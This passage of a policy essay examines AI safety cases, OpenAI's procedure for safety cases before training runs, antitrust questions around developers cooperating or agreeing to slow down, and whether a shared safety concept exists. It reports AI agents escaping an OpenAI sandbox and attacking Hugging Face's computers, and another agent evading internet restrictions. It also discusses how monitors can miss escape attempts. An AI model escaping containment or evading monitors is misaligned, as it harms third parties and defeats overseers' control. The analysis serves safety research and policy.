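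Five respondents, about 7 per cent, thought sharing safety cases was not yet technically feasible. Only two measures drew more doubt about feasibility, and sharing safety cases also scored relatively low for effectiveness. Reporting incidents and security threats scored much higher for effectiveness, with 70 to 91 per cent agreeing that it would reduce risk, depending on the kind of risk.

The survey offers little evidence on whether rivals would share safety cases with one another, because Uuk and colleagues describe the measure as disclosure to a regulator. Only six respondents worked in industry. The researchers also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure and that a competent regulator oversaw it, yet some still expected evasion.

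A regulator could limit the abuse of secrecy by requiring the full report and deciding for itself what to keep from the public. Some secrecy would be justified even if firms had no commercial reason for it. If a developer publishes its test questions, they may end up in the next model's training data, and that model will then pass without having the ability the test was meant to measure. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a virus may also teach readers something about making one.

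### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of OpenAI's customers was using the agents, so a safety case for public release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, addresses this earlier stage, focusing on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. OpenAI wants structured safety documents before any such run on a frontier model continues. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because models behave in unexpected ways at each new level of ability.

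The argument has to cover three things: how the training discourages bad behaviour, how the computers contain the model, and how people or software watch it. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure around it:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another member of staff writes a "dissent report" that looks for gaps and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
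3. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If someone discovers a problem that may invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect at once.
6. After a serious incident, the company investigates, tells any outsiders affected, and publishes what it found.

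The dissent report follows Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to look for defeaters, and beginning before training answers part of Feakins and colleagues' criticism. However, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the September guidelines did not cover deployment inside or outside the company. Feakins and colleagues object to splitting a safety case by stages because decisions at one stage affect the others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release.

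Everyone with a veto works for the company whose training run is at stake. The guidelines partly make up for this by giving auditors enough access to check the case and opening it to internal oversight bodies. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought the plan might not be enough but that, if OpenAI carried it out in full, it would be "miles ahead of where we are today". OpenAI has published the method, as Waymo did for its robotaxis, but apparently no completed safety case. No other developer seems to have adopted the method.

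### Cooperating on safety and agreeing to slow down

In a 2021 article on AI and antitrust, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined proposals for cooperation between AI developers, mainly under EU law. They found that several could conflict with competition rules unless the firms designed them carefully. One proposal was OpenAI's promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-minded rival that came close to building human-level AI. Keeping that promise would remove a competitor from the market, whereas joint research on testing would not.

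In practice, AI developers began cooperating by sharing information about dangers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats from attackers, and worrying new capabilities. Such exchanges resemble incident reports more than safety cases, and a developer can take part without explaining why it considers its model safe.

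On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He urged developers to slow down so that safety work could catch up, starting with independent evaluators inside each company. He wrote that for the firms to coordinate, the US government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

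How narrow the waiver would be is open to dispute. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes it as permission for rivals to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. According to Law360, AI companies were seeking a broad exemption by October.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see an agreement on pace as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing law on joint research gives only partial protection. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge thinks the companies put themselves in a difficult position by what they said. He suggests in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that they could have stressed joint safety protocols and presented slower releases only as a consequence.

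Agreeing to meet a safety requirement before training is different from agreeing on a start date. Suppose three developers agree that each will complete a safety case for containment before it starts a large training run. If one finishes in three weeks and another in ten, the faster one can start right away, so it still gains by being good at safety. If they agree instead that nobody will start before March, it gains nothing by finishing early. The first agreement may delay all three, but only the second restricts when they may compete.

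David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic about agreements to prevent a catastrophe. He argues that such agreements increase output and are protected by the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which lets firms accept restrictions that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs. The doctrine could cover a promise to wait for results from a shared testing laboratory, but it would be harder to apply to a pause outside any joint project. Roger Alford, another former official of the division, warns that developers who jointly decided not to deploy a safety measure might face the sort of charge that the diesel carmakers did.

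Antitrust enforcers showed little enthusiasm for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together, though he stressed that this was his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express. The Justice Department's Stanley Woodward offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* includes Woodward's and Kanter's remarks and mentions reports that the Justice Department was considering new guidance.

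OpenAI did not think it needed a waiver for its current talks. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. This weakens any claim that competition law prevents developers from working on a common safety case, though a company's lawyers could still object to the result of such talks.

The agencies' closest precedent is a 2014 statement that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Mondaq considers it a useful model for sharing information about flaws and defences, but not for agreements about capabilities or release dates. Private plaintiffs could still sue, because new guidance of this kind would not bind them.

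Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a similarly limited measure, which would let AI companies share information about loss of control of AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports, citing Bloomberg, that lawmakers had added the proposal to the annual defence bill. As described, the measure would protect companies that warn their rivals about these risks, but it would not protect an agreement between them to pause.

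Two other events that month barely changed the legal position. On 29 September six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and only Congress could exempt the companies from the Sherman Act. The next day an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the AI industry. Axios described the investigation as an inquiry into AI safety, and nothing in these reports suggests that the FTC objected to shared safety methods. A company under investigation may still be more careful about meeting its rivals.

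### Who would write the common standard

Smaller competitors worry more about who sets the rules than about a slowdown. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing them under a waiver. The commentator aicentral argues in *The "Safety" Cartel* that a firm that helps set the safety threshold for a class of models also influences when a rival's model may go on sale.

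In late September, thezvi reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The body should face little trouble under competition law if it follows the usual conditions for standards bodies, including open participation and voluntary compliance. But if the founders write a test around their own safeguards and persuade large customers to accept no other, Cohere could complain that it has been shut out, as excluded manufacturers have before.

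OpenAI's latest proposal combines a common safety case with a limit on development. On 1 December its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for common standards limiting how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate whenever its models were about to pass a set threshold. OpenAI argues that common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones. It had paused training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, though this put it at a competitive disadvantage.

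The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Developers would face the least legal risk if a government imposed the limits, and the most if they enforced the limits against one another.

It also lacks a reliable way to measure when a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI favours perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next piece of a text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. But developers cut text into pieces of different sizes, which changes the figure even for equally good models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

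### Whether there is a safety concept to share

Car makers could write down E-Gas because they already knew how to keep an electronic throttle safe. Bloomfield and Rushby give two reasons to doubt that AI developers are in that position. Engineers of critical systems first describe the environment, then decide what the system must do in it, look for hazards, and set safety requirements to deal with them. The maker of a general-purpose model can hardly describe the environment, because it doesn't know whether customers will use the model to tutor children or run a power station. Later, engineers have to show how the system works and that it meets the requirements, but nobody understands a large trained network well enough to do that.

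The American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but it considers software only as part of a particular aircraft. A safety case for an AI model on its own resembles a certificate for software that might later fly any aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby would leave much of the hazard analysis to the companies that build applications, and ask which general claims about a model would help those companies most.

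Bloomfield and Rushby also complained in 2025 that none of the corporate or national frameworks they had examined mentioned guards, diversity or layers of defence. Developers mostly proposed to make a model safer by adjusting the model itself, which the pair compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". One exception was Guaranteed Safe AI, a research proposal to check a system's behaviour against a formal specification and a model of the world. It covered only three of Bloomfield and Rushby's eight steps and left out hazard analysis.

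The complaint about layers is now partly out of date. OpenAI's November account describes sandboxes, virtual machines, a network with no internet access, and separate monitoring of what its models do. A training run inside such a system also has a much better defined environment than a public chatbot. The developer owns the computers, can list every connection, and can state a requirement that engineers know how to test, such as that nothing in the run can reach the live internet. If developers converge on a safety concept soon, it is therefore more likely to be containment during training than anything that covers public use.

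But the concept is not yet proven. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox in July, and in September another agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI concluded from the July escape that sandboxes alone are not enough, so it also relies on monitors. Monitoring an agent is harder than the equivalent task in a car, because E-Gas can calculate roughly how much torque a driver has asked for, but there is no formula for what an honest agent would do next.

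Suppose a training run includes a million tasks and the model tries to escape in 100 of them. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of the attempts misses one, and the model escapes if it finds a hole in the sandbox on that attempt. If the monitor is a model similar to the one being trained, it may also miss the same tricks every time. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

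Developers could still agree on criteria and templates before they agree on a design. In September OpenAI called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and agreed minimum safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Aviation offers some support for this order. The American regulator limited catastrophic failures to one in a billion hours without prescribing a design, and manufacturers met the limit in different ways. However, they could use the failure rates of a computer's parts to estimate how often it would fail. An AI developer has no comparable way to show that it meets a limit of one catastrophe in ten million years.

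More modest criteria would be easier to apply. Developers could agree on what a robustness claim means, how hard testers must try to bring out a dangerous ability, what to do if a model seems to recognise a test, and who writes the dissent report. They could do this without using the same sandbox or revealing how they train their models, and an outside reviewer could then compare two safety cases.

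They would have to revise even these criteria often. A standard written in 2024 might reasonably have relied on the argument that models could not carry out serious cyberattacks. Two years later, OpenAI could no longer make that argument for its best model.
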